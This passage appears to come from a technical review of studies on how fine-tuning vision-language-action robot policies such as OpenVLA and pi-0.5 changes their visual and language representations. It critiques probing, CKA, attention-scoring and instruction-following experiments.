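| C-RADIOv3 (teacher) | 87.31% |

Kachaev and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning "substantially reduces probing accuracy" and harms the representation. Accuracy drops by 2.4 points, so the probe misclassifies about 22.5 photographs in every 100 instead of 20.1. The probe can still recover most of what it could before fine-tuning.

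The results have no error bars, and every run used the same random seed and data split. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 photographs per category. If the test used all of them, sampling error would be about 0.6 points for each model, so the choice of test photographs alone probably does not explain the drop. A second fine-tuning run or different probe settings could still give a different result. Kachaev and colleagues say they kept the comparison fair by training every probe with the same learning rate and no penalty on large weights, but fixed settings can suit one model's activations better than another's. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, tuning the penalty changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points on average.

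The paper says that the probes read OpenVLA's "intermediate visual layers", which could mean either the vision encoder or the patch tokens in the backbone, and it gives no layer numbers. The drop could therefore also have occurred because the information moved to another layer.

The baseline also limits the conclusion. The pretrained OpenVLA had already gone through broad robot training, so the 2.4-point loss covers only the last stage of training. The table has no score for the original VLM, Prismatic-7B, so the total loss from that model onward could be much larger or close to zero.

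ImageNet photographs also differ from robot scenes. They usually show one prominent object, which suits an average over all tokens, while a ketchup bottle on a cluttered table may cover only a few patches. ImageNet's categories also include many animals that a kitchen robot will never handle. The features could become worse at distinguishing dog breeds while still distinguishing ketchup from milk, or the reverse.

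The aligned model's score does not show that alignment preserved OpenVLA's original knowledge. The loss trained its hidden states at layer 16 of the backbone to match C-RADIOv3's features, which are better than OpenVLA's for this test. A model that imitates those features should improve on ImageNet even if it recovers nothing that robot training removed. The aligned model also scores higher than the pretrained policy, so at least part of the gain must be new.

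### Overlapping clusters in a t-SNE plot

Kachaev and colleagues also compared how OpenVLA and two VLMs, Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL, represent cups, bottles and knives. They showed each model photographs of these objects from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and asked "Do you see" followed by the object's name. They recorded the hidden state at the name and reduced it to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. In the middle layers of Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL, the three kinds of object form separate clusters. In OpenVLA they overlap heavily, which the researchers call representation collapse.

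A linear probe can perfectly separate classes that overlap in this way, because it can use a single direction, whereas t-SNE works from distances across all directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average cup and the average bottle lie 6 units apart along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along it. A linear classifier using this direction is right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the hidden states also vary along 100 other directions, each with a standard deviation of 5, for reasons unrelated to the object. The average squared distance is then 5,002 between two cups and 5,038 between a cup and a bottle, while individual squared distances vary by around 700. A cup's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to be bottles as cups, so t-SNE will mix the two groups.

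The choice of token makes it even less likely that the information has disappeared. If each question named the object in its photograph, as the description suggests, the hidden states began as the vectors for three different words, and a probe could separate them without using the image. The overlap in OpenVLA would then mean that other variation had come to account for most of the distance between the states, and the clean clusters in the VLMs would not prove that those models had recognised the objects. The paper's appendix calls the plots "illustrative only" and refers to the ImageNet probe for quantitative conclusions, although that probe used different tokens, images and categories.

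### Asking the policy what it sees

VL-Think, a set of tests that Kachaev and colleagues built on SimplerEnv, covers knowledge that robot demonstrations rarely exercise. Each scene contains several boards printed with colours, shapes, arrows, numbers or signs. In the question-answering version, the model is given a still image and is asked whether a named board is present and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. An answer counts only if both parts are correct.

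| Domain | Prismatic (pretrained VLM) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Laundry symbols | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Arrow direction | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Weather icons | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public information signs | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

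These drops are far larger than the one on ImageNet. The comparison starts from the VLM, so it includes the effect of broad robot training. The reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 are small compared with most of the changes, but not with the change on odd and even numbers. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the policy keeps knowledge of colour because colour helps with control and appears in robot data, while traffic signs and weather icons do neither.

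A policy can also fail these questions because it has lost the ability to answer in words. Shi and colleagues warn that poor text from a VLA policy may reflect a mismatch in output format as well as a loss of grounding. If the requested board is always present in one of three positions, a model that answers "yes" and guesses the position would score about 0.33. OpenVLA scores below this in five of the eight domains, so some of its answers may have been unusable.

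Format cannot be the whole explanation, because colour questions require the same kind of answer as the others and OpenVLA answers them as well as Prismatic does. Unless the wording of the other questions disrupts OpenVLA's answers more than the wording of the colour questions does, the policy has lost either its knowledge of the symbols or the ability to connect that knowledge to a position in the image. Probing the patch tokens for the symbols could distinguish these two possibilities, since a probe needs no text output.

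Alignment raised accuracy on the ImageNet probe above the pretrained policy's, but scores on traffic signs, arrows and laundry symbols hardly changed, and the score on weather icons fell. Better features for classifying photographs evidently do not restore the ability to answer questions about symbols. Kachaev and colleagues write that alignment lifts both colour and shape scores above the VLM's, but their results support this only for colour. On shape, the aligned policy scores 0.48 and the VLM 0.59.

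Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme loss in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. They fine-tuned a small VLM with a 500-million-parameter language model directly on robot demonstrations and tracked its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects, attributes and spatial relations in photographs. Within 10,000 training steps, the model lost 94% of its original accuracy, so it answered at most 6% of the questions correctly. Many GQA questions are yes-or-no, so a model that still gave valid answers would score much higher by guessing. This suggests that the model had largely stopped answering questions, and its low score is therefore little evidence about whether its hidden states still distinguish objects.

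Dalal and colleagues countered the collapse with Anchor-Align, which adds two terms to the action loss. One penalises differences between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original VLM, at every layer of the language model. With both terms, the model kept about 65% of its GQA accuracy, so training on actions does not have to destroy question answering. But because the penalty keeps both the visual features and the text-producing layers close to the original, the result does not show which of them ordinary fine-tuning had damaged.

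### Features that improve for control

Fine-tuning also adds information that the robot needs. The second term in Anchor-Align trains the model to name the direction of the coming movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same image it uses to choose an action. Dalal and colleagues report that linear probes can then better decode the direction of motion from the backbone. This is expected from training on direction labels, but it means that a single model can preserve more of the VLM's knowledge and also become more informative about actions.

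*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared image encoders before and after such adaptation. It attached the same action network to each encoder and trained that network on two simulated benchmarks for two-armed robots, once with the encoder frozen and once with the encoder also learning. This set-up isolates what happens to the visual features, although these are not complete VLA policies. Fine-tuning raised success rates for all five encoders on both benchmarks, by 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points on RoboCasa and by 2.2 to 26.1 on RoboTwin.

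The researchers also trained small transformers to read several quantities from the patch tokens, including the robot's own state and the movement commanded between two frames. They found that fine-tuning can improve how well the movement is read even when other measurements get worse. A fall in one score therefore doesn't prove general damage, since the encoder may have lost one kind of information while gaining another that matters more for the task.

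When Liang and colleagues replaced all the patch tokens in a view with their average and retrained the action network, success on RoboCasa fell from 32.3% to 9.9% with the encoder DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% with its successor, DINOv3. The average may still identify the scene, but it loses the local detail a robot needs to grasp an object. Kachaev and colleagues used an average of this kind in their ImageNet probe, so the probe could miss both damage and improvement in the features that matter most for control.

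### Physical properties at the object's name and in the image

A robot would benefit from knowing that a milk carton it lifts is heavy or that an egg it grips is fragile. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) tested how well linear probes recover such properties from seven VLA policies, including OpenVLA, pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and from the VLMs they are built on. The study covers 200 objects from OXE, a large pool of robot recordings, and 88 from DROID, another collection. Each object has labels for five physical properties (mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size) and seven others, such as category, material and price.

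The labels came from GPT-4.1, which answered questions such as which of two named objects is heavier. Where human ratings or measurements existed, its answers agreed with them in 79% to 97% of cases, but friction and price had no such check. For properties with an order, the probe receives the hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two objects and predicts that object $i$ ranks higher if

$$w^\top(x_i - x_j) + b > 0$$

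Guessing gives 50%. All the test objects were absent from training, so the probe could not succeed by memorising a rank for each one.

In the pretrained policies, probes for most properties worked best on the tokens of the object's name. On those tokens, probes scored 19 points above chance for mass and fragility and about 30 for sound and price. Probes for category and material scored 41 and 37 points above chance, but they choose among several labels, so their chance level is lower and leaves more room above it. Comparing mass and fragility with sound and price is fairer because all four properties use the same pairwise test.

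Xu then compared each policy with its original VLM. At the object's name, decodability fell for 11 of the 12 properties. Three of the four largest drops were in fragility (10 points), mass (8) and deformability (7). For mass, accuracy fell from about 77% to 69%. At the patch tokens of the third-person camera, decodability rose by 2 points on average and by 8 for mass. Broad robot training therefore seems to weaken the information about an object that can be decoded at its name, while the image features stay the same or improve slightly.

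The size of these changes is uncertain because they are averages over seven pairs of models, without confidence intervals, and the 780 test pairs from OXE involve only 40 objects. An average can also hide opposite changes in different policies. Still, a fall in 11 of 12 properties suggests a real change at the name tokens, even if the ranking of the drops is unreliable.

Xu also used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to measure whether each property organises the hidden states. Across all pairs of objects, RSA computes the rank correlation between their distance in the hidden states and their difference in the property. Probes could decode fragility from every group of tokens, yet its RSA score was zero or below in the camera and action tokens, so a property can be decodable without organising the hidden states. Broad robot training changed the overall organisation little, and the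 properties kept nearly the same ranking as in the VLMs.

For the final step, LIBERO fine-tuning, Xu could use only RSA, because 13 objects are too few for a reliable probe. At the object's name, scores fell by an average of 0.01 for the physical properties and 0.07 for the others. Material fell the most, by 0.14. In the third-person view, scores fell by 0.04 for the physical properties and rose by 0.03 for the others. These changes are small and come from only 13 objects, nearly all of them kitchen items, so the study offers only weak evidence about how task fine-tuning affects physical knowledge.

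Xu next tested whether policies adjust for an object's mass when they lift it. In one LIBERO task, the simulated milk carton's mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and the instruction changed from "the milk" to "the full carton of milk". In other tasks, visible coffee or soup filled a mug or bowl. For three of the six policies, these changes altered the commands just after the grasp no more than rerunning the original task did. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full container, but it slowed down just as much for an "empty" one. The other two, pi-0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, lifted faster when the contents were visible, although people lift heavier objects more slowly. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so policies don't learn to separate mass from size from its demonstrations. They still encode some information about mass from earlier training, but they do not use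 it to adjust the lift.

### Which parts of each policy change most

OpenVLA and pi-0.5 do not change in the same places. Shi and colleagues compared the three training stages using linear CKA. For two sets of centred activations $X$ and $Y$, with one row per example, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if both sets arrange the examples identically, even if one is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. Shi and colleagues averaged the image tokens, the text tokens and all tokens together, computed CKA between matching layers at different stages, and then averaged over layers.

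In pi-0.5, the text representations changed most. In OpenVLA, they stayed largely intact, and the changes were mostly in the image tokens and the average over all tokens. Differences in attention may contribute to this contrast, since text and image tokens in pi-0.5 exchange information in both directions. Shi and colleagues also found that the match between pi-0.5's image and text representations varied more from layer to layer.

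A low CKA score means the model's representations are arranged differently, but it doesn't mean information has been lost. Suppose a model has two independent features of equal variance, one for the object and one for the position of the arm. If fine-tuning makes the arm feature ten times larger and leaves the object feature unchanged, CKA falls from 1 to 0.71, although a linear probe can recover the object as accurately as before. OpenVLA may be an example, since its image representations changed the most while its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 2.4 points in the final training step.

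The CKA results also depend on the inputs. Shi and colleagues used neutral descriptions, such as "A photo of a robot" followed by the task, instead of the prompts the policies normally receive. They did not compute scores for random features or shuffled examples, so only the relative pattern is informative. That pattern may help explain Xu's average drop at the object's name, because three of the seven policies in Xu's study come from the same VLM as pi-0.5. If text representations change most in this family, the average may overstate the loss in OpenVLA.

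The losses appear to be selective. Broad robot training appears to make probes at the object's name 7 to 10 points less accurate at decoding fragility, mass and deformability, but probes of the image tokens show no similar loss. OpenVLA's answers about shapes, arrows and signs become 19 to 38 points less accurate, though some of that drop may be lost skill in answering. Its answers about colour stay as good as before. The only study to probe object categories directly before and after task fine-tuning found a drop of 2.4 points. None of these studies used linear probes to follow the same everyday objects through all three training stages, so how much a policy forgets about objects such as ketchup and milk has not been measured.

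## Policies that encode the named object and pick another

A policy's activations can contain the name of the requested object while the arm reaches for a different one. Jiang and colleagues studied this in pi-0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, whose training also includes predicting future video. Each scene in LIBERO's Object suite has six grocery items, and the demonstrations always put the same one in the basket. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the target's name in the instruction, for example from "ketchup" to "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Every replacement object was visible, within reach and familiar from training. They repeated the test with pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on a real robot, using six arrangements of the same six objects.

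| Setting | Policy | Headed for original target | Completed task with it | Headed for named object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | pi-0.5 | 86.5% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 90.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Real robot | pi-0.5 | 80.8% | 74.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
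| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 90.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

In most trials, the robot competently completed a task it had not been asked to do. All the real scenes contained the same objects, so only their arrangement could have indicated the original target.

A similar failure occurs on the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. *ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) replayed each starting state once for every object the robot could be asked to move. Ten policies followed all the instructions on 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, while choosing objects at random would achieve 16%. The policies scored below chance because a robot that always prefers one object can never satisfy every request. An agent built on GPT-6 followed all the instructions on 44 of 50 states, so the requests were feasible. Each training task behind these scenes has one fixed goal, and the policies never needed the instruction to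 choose between objects.

### Sensitivity to wording

The policies do respond to language to some extent. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the nouns in the instruction with random ones, or replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and measured success on the original task. On the Object suite, pi-0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of trials with the correct instruction, 96.6% with random nouns and 64.9% with a random sentence. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, the figures were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%.

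The noun test is milder than it sounds, because the target's name stayed in the instruction in half of the Object tasks. The researchers replaced only words from a list of 45 object names, which includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing".

Naming another visible item also disrupted pi-0.5 without redirecting it. The arm still headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials, but completed the original task in only 69.5%.

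Jiang and colleagues used what they call a layerwise action lens to see how such changes affect the computation of an action. A policy normally converts the hidden states of its action tokens into movements after the last layer. The lens applies the same conversion after every earlier layer, at each step of refining the action from noise. For one successful run per model, they recalculated the actions at every planning point with altered instructions, keeping the images, robot state and starting noise the same. They then measured the mean squared difference from the actions predicted with the original instruction.

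Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by the names of other visible objects and then the names of absent objects. With one run per model, this order may depend on the chosen task and words. The measure also gives only the size of the change in predictions, not its direction. A request for milk could change how the arm approaches the ketchup without bringing it closer to the milk.

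### The label is in the instruction

Jiang and colleagues next trained linear probes on pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to test whether the policies still encode the new target's name. They paired each of the ten LIBERO scenes with a request for each of its six objects, for 60 conditions. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states of the instruction tokens, standardised each dimension and fitted a ridge regression with one output per object. They trained each output to be 1 if the instruction named its object and 0 otherwise, and took the object with the highest output as the probe's prediction. Another probe predicted the scene in the same way. The real-robot set had six scenes and six requests, for 36 conditions.

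Both probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out conditions in both models, before and after fine-tuning. The target probe could succeed without any processing by the policy, because the instruction tokens include the target's name. Before the first layer, "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" produces the same averaged vector in every scene, so the ten possible instructions produce only ten vectors, which a linear probe can easily separate. Each instruction occurs in six scenes, so the training set will usually contain exact copies of a held-out condition's text. Transformer layers add to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the name tends to remain recoverable unless later computation cancels it out.

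The paper cites Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks but reports no control task. It also doesn't specify whether the test set held out whole scenes. Neither precaution would have removed the leak:

- A held-out scene uses the same sentences as the other scenes.
- A probe could learn random labels for the ten names as easily as the real ones, so selectivity would be close to zero.

With 60 examples and thousands of dimensions, a perfect fit to the training data means little in any case.

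Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a more suitable comparison for language models. Their method measures what a representation reveals about a property beyond a baseline, such as the identity of the word. In terms of ordinary mutual information, if $T$ is the target label, $R$ the hidden state and $W$ the name in the instruction, then

$$I(T;R \mid W) \le H(T \mid W) = 0$$

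The name determines the label completely, so the hidden state can't predict the label any better than the name alone does. No analysis of these labels could show that the policy connected the word to an object in the image.

The result rules out one explanation, that fine-tuning erased the requested name from the instruction tokens. Jiang and colleagues draw this limited conclusion and state that the probe does not establish that the policy uses the name or has correctly linked it to the image.

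### Scene identity comes from the camera

The scene probe gives better evidence, because the instruction does not describe the scene. Each name occurs in six of the ten LIBERO scenes and in all six real scenes, so a probe that used only the name could guess the scene correctly about one time in six. Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that information from outside the text, almost certainly from the cameras, reaches the instruction tokens.

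The kind of visual information that arrives is less clear. Each scene in the test has a single fixed starting configuration, which the training and test conditions share, so the probe only has to tell ten familiar views apart and can use any consistent difference between them. The same tokens could contain the word "milk" and rough features that identify the scene without any link to the milk carton.

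### Contribution, attention and organisation

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributes to the action. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a token with a large weight may pass on a very small vector. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by the vector it transmits. For action token $i$ and source token $j$, they computed

$$e_{ij}=\sum_{\ell,h}A^{\ell}_{hij}\,v^{\ell}_{hj}W^{O,\ell}_{h},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}$$

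where $A$ is the attention weight in layer $\ell$ and attention head $h$, $v$ is the source token's value vector, and $W^O$ maps it into the action token's hidden state. Adding up $s_{ij}$ over the instruction tokens gives their share of the total.

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

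The researchers describe these contributions as weak, but an instruction has far fewer tokens than an image. If ten instruction tokens supply 26% of the total and 512 image tokens from two cameras supply the other 74%, each instruction token contributes on average about 18 times as much as each image token. In pi-0.5, image tokens can also attend to the instruction, and the measure counts any language information they carry as vision.

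The instruction's share also doesn't predict how much the wording matters. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the share was over 25%, random nouns left pi-0.5's success rate almost unchanged (98.8% before, 99.0% after). On RoboTwin, where the share was only 1.7%, they lowered it from 72.8% to 60.3%.

Jiang and colleagues show one example of visual attention in pi-0.5. When the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the target's name stays on the tomato sauce, and the robot still picks up the tomato sauce. They present the example as representative but give no rate across scenes, and they do not claim that attention caused the choice.

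Finally, they examine what accounts for most of the variation between instruction representations, using UMAP, which like t-SNE reduces the hidden states to two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, pi-0.5's 60 conditions cluster by requested object. After fine-tuning, they still cluster by object in the first layer, but they cluster by scene in the intermediate layers and are more scattered in the last layer.

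To put numbers on this change, the researchers used shared semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF). The method approximates every hidden state, from before and after fine-tuning, as a combination of the same 12 patterns, each with a weight of zero or more. For each pattern, the researchers then calculated how much of the variation in its weights the scene and the request explain:

$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_T,\qquad U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_S$$

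Here $R^2_S$, $R^2_T$ and $R^2_{ST}$ are the proportions explained by the scene, by the target and by both together. If the two together explain 90% and the target alone explains 30%, the scene's unique contribution is 60%. After fine-tuning, the scene's unique contribution rose and the target's fell for all 12 patterns, at every analysed layer from the second onwards.

With so few conditions, even meaningless weights would give each factor a unique contribution of about 15% on average. This inflates the scores both before and after fine-tuning, so it does not explain the shift. Because the scores are proportions, $U_{\text{target}}$ falls if scene differences become much larger while the differences between names stay the same size. No information is lost in that case, so the probe can remain perfect. The shift fits the robots' preference for the original target, but Jiang and colleagues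 do not claim that it causes the preference.

### Names that lead to places

Policies could also pick the original target for different reasons. One may recognise the scene and repeat its usual task, while another may respond to the name but go to where that object stood in training. The Object suite makes the second behaviour easy to learn because its targets occupy only two positions. Li and colleagues found that two policies trained on LIBERO followed new requests in 99–100% of runs when the requested object stood at one of these positions. When it stood elsewhere, one policy followed the request in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none.

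Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished the two habits by recording where the gripper first closed. They kept the scene the same but requested a different object, one whose training position differed from the original target's. OpenVLA-OFT went to the original target's position in all 100 episodes. Pi-0.5 went there in 36 of 200 episodes. In 157, it went to the requested object's training position, where a different object now stood, and in two it closed on the requested object itself.

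This result conflicts with the behaviour of pi-0.5 in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. A policy that goes to the named object's usual place should often pick up a third object, but in 99.5% of their trials the policy headed for either the original target or the named one. The checkpoints, the scoring or the choice of requests may explain the difference. Their results for pi-0.5 may not apply to other tests of the same model.

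Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an object's name affects the model's representation of the image patches that show it. They replaced only the requested object's name with that of another visible object and measured the change in each patch token's keys and values, the vectors that other tokens use when they attend to it. In pi-0.5, patches on the two named objects changed more than patches containing neither in all ten tasks, and the median ratio between these changes was 1.6 to 1.9 for the keys. In its predecessor, pi-0, the named objects' patches changed less than the others, with a ratio of 0.4 to 0.5. Pi-0.5 therefore connects names to objects in the image, which the probe on the instruction tokens could not show.

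Zhang and colleagues found that attention from the name "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for the BBQ sauce, although attention from most other names went to the objects they named. The attention example with tomato sauce and BBQ sauce may therefore be a poor guide to how pi-0.5 behaves with other groceries.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues found causal evidence, which Jiang and colleagues lacked. They swapped the requested object with another, so that it was no longer in its training position, and counted how often pi-0.5 reached it. When they blocked the image tokens from attending to the instruction, the count fell from 29 of 200 episodes to zero. When they blocked only the action tokens from attending directly to the instruction, it rose to 64. The policy does use the link between name and image to guide the arm, but a direct route from instruction to action often overrides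 it.

### Symbolic states in OpenVLA

Text can also reveal a probe's answer without containing the label. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, wanted to monitor OpenVLA with a separate system that reasons about statements such as "the bowl is on the plate". They used a version fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite and recorded five successful episodes of each of the ten tasks. They trained two linear probes at each of 33 stages (the input embeddings and the outputs of the 32 layers). One probe predicted object relations and properties, and the other predicted the state of the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl.

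Probe accuracy was above 90% at most layers. The researchers held out whole episodes, but the training and test sets could still include the same ten tasks, whose starting layouts differ only in the positions of the two black bowls. Lu and colleagues note that the description of the target bowl's location "serves as an identifier" of the task. A probe can therefore predict most of the starting relations by identifying the sentence, without any information from the image.

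Unequal label frequencies raise the scores further. The researchers removed labels that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames but did not balance the rest. If a relation holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicts "false" is 95% accurate. Probes on the input embeddings could also have learned to predict the most common label, but they did clearly worse than probes on later layers. OpenVLA's layers therefore seem to make some of these states easier to decode.

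The changing states are more informative, because the instruction is the same before and after the grasp. But every recorded episode succeeded, so the events always happened in the same order, and a probe could score well by estimating how far the task had progressed. Testing the probe on failed grasps, where the arm lifts without the bowl, would show whether it detects the grasp itself.

Lu and colleagues expected object relations to be most readable in early layers and action states in later ones, but found no such pattern. They suggest that the lack of variety in their data made the task too easy at every layer. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), whose probes predicted state transitions instead of current states, did find that the middle layers gave the best results of the four tested (7, 15, 22 and 30). Small neural networks never did significantly better than linear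 probes in 48 comparisons, so the advantage of the middle layers does not seem specific to linear readouts.

### A probe for visual identity

A test of whether a policy can still tell ketchup from milk by sight should probe the patch tokens that cover each object, and the instruction should not name either one. Xu probed patch tokens while the instruction named the object, and GPT-4.1 had assigned the property labels from the objects' names alone. In pi-0.5, patch tokens can attend to the instruction, so a probe on them could recover a property such as fragility from the object's name, whereas OpenVLA's patch tokens never receive the text. A neutral instruction, such as "pick up the object and place it in the basket", would allow a fair comparison of the two models.

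Each item should appear equally often in every position and alongside every other item, so that the probe can't infer an item from its position or its neighbors. The test set should consist of familiar items in whole arrangements that the probe has never seen. It should also include pairs of images that differ only in that two items have swapped positions. If the ketchup and the milk swap, the probe's answers at those two positions should swap too. A probe that relies on position or on the scene would give the same answers for both images, so it would score zero if a pair counts only when every answer is correct. Fitting new probes on the same images for the pretrained VLM, the pretrained VLA and the fine-tuned VLA would show at which stage the items become harder to tell apart.

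A related probe can test the link between word and object by using the hidden state at the word "milk" to predict the milk carton's position, which the text does not state. If positions vary independently of names and each scene comes with several requests, neither the word nor the scene alone is enough to predict the position. Testing on new arrangements prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising combinations of word and scene. If a policy passed the test at the patches but failed this one, its patch activations would distinguish the carton from the bottle, but the carton's location would not be linearly decodable from the hidden state at "milk".

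## How attention is scored against annotated image regions

A probe on the image patches over a milk carton can show that a policy distinguishes milk from ketchup, but not whether the tokens that produce the movement use information from those patches. Attention weights give more direct evidence of this. To score them, a researcher outlines the relevant objects in the camera image and measures how well the attention map matches the outline. Shi and colleagues scored pi-0.5 and OpenVLA this way on LIBERO's Long suite. The score depends on how the researcher builds the map and draws the outline, and it means little unless it is compared with the score of an uninformative map.

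### From weights to a map

An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the token it is updating and a key vector $k_j$ for every token that this one can draw on. The weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in these vectors. The weights add up to 1 over all tokens, including the text. OpenVLA's backbone has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a single token yields 1,024 maps over the 256 patches.

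The researcher first chooses which token's attention weights to score. Weights from the word "ketchup" show which image patches feed the hidden state at that word, so they help test whether the policy connects the name to the bottle. The last text token follows the whole instruction, and OpenVLA uses it to compute the first number of the action. Action tokens are the most directly tied to the robot's movement, and Shi and colleagues average over all of them. Pi-0.5 has 50 action tokens, but *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that actions planned in one sequence place nearly identical weights on the image and text, so averaging should lose little information. Scores from different tokens are not comparable, because the word "ketchup" may attend to the bottle while the action tokens attend to the gripper.

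Next, the researcher averages the heads and rescales the weights to sum to 1 over the image. The order of these two steps affects the result. Suppose one head places 50% of its weight on the image but none on the ketchup, while another places only 2% on the image, all of it on the ketchup. Averaging first gives the ketchup 3.8% of the rescaled weight, while rescaling each head first gives it 50%.

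Attention weights are simple to overlay on the image if each image token represents one square patch, as in OpenVLA. Some VLMs compress the patches into fewer tokens with no fixed positions. For these models, *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) maps attention back to the image by multiplying the answer's attention weights on the compressed tokens by those tokens' weights on the patches.

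### Outlining the objects

A simulator records which object each pixel shows, so it supplies exact outlines without extra work. For a real robot, a researcher can use segmentation models. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources in a system that detects failures of VLA policies from their attention to objects. They used Grounding DINO to find the objects in the first frame from text prompts, and SAM 2 to follow them through the video. The models merged a cabinet and its three drawers into one object, and the tracked outline of the gripper spread into the arm. When the models' outlines replaced the simulator's for everything except the gripper, the system detected at most five percentage points fewer failures.

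Human gaze is another kind of annotation. An eye tracker records where a person looks while performing or watching the task, and the researcher blurs these points into a density map. Gaze marks what the person needed to see at that moment, which might be the rim of the basket rather than the whole bottle. The robot may need different information, so a mismatch with human gaze is not necessarily an error.

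Outlines follow pixels, while attention comes in patches. In OpenVLA each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels. A bottle 28 pixels wide and 70 tall has the area of ten patches, but if it does not line up with the grid it can touch 18. Counting every patch it touches would then nearly double its apparent size. Darwish and colleagues avoid this by giving partial credit:

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o}$$

Here $a_p$ is the share of image attention on patch $p$, and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch that object $o$ covers.

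### Three scores and their chance levels

Shi and colleagues use three scores. Let $A_j$ be the average attention on patch $j$ and $M$ the set of patches inside the outline. Attention mass is the share of image attention that falls inside:

$$\mathrm{Mass}(M)=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}A_j}{\sum_j A_j}$$

Attention IoU keeps only the set $H$ of patches at or above the 90th percentile of attention, and divides its overlap with the outline by the combined area of the two:

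$$\mathrm{IoU}_{90}(M)=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}$$

The peak-hit rate is the proportion of frames in which the single most-attended patch lies inside the outline. For one frame,

$$\mathrm{Hit}(M)=\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j A_j\in M\right]$$

Mass uses the size of every weight, but its denominator excludes attention to the text. If 10% of a token's attention goes to the image, a mass of 0.5 means the object receives 5% of the total. IoU uses only the ranking of the patches, so it selects the top tenth even when the map is almost flat and tiny differences determine the order.

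On OpenVLA's 16-by-16 grid, the top tenth contains 26 patches. Suppose the ketchup bottle covers 13. Even if all 13 are among the top 26, the IoU is only 13/26, or 0.5. If the top patches are unrelated to the bottle's location, about 1.3 of them will fall on it by chance, because 26 × 13/256 = 1.3. The expected IoU is then about 1.3/(26 + 13 − 1.3), or 0.035. An IoU of 0.15 is therefore more than four times the chance level, though it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1. For both mass and peak-hit rate, the chance level is the bottle's share of the area, 13/256 or 5.1%.

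Researchers often include the robot in the outline, since a policy needs the gripper's position. The table below shows how the scores change if the arm covers another 40 patches. The last row is for an invented map with 5 of its top patches on the bottle and 12 on the arm.

| | Bottle only (13 patches) | Bottle and arm (53 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass expected by chance | 5.1% | 20.7% |
| Peak-hit rate expected by chance | 5.1% | 20.7% |
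| IoU expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Highest possible IoU | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| IoU of the example map | 0.15 | 0.27 |

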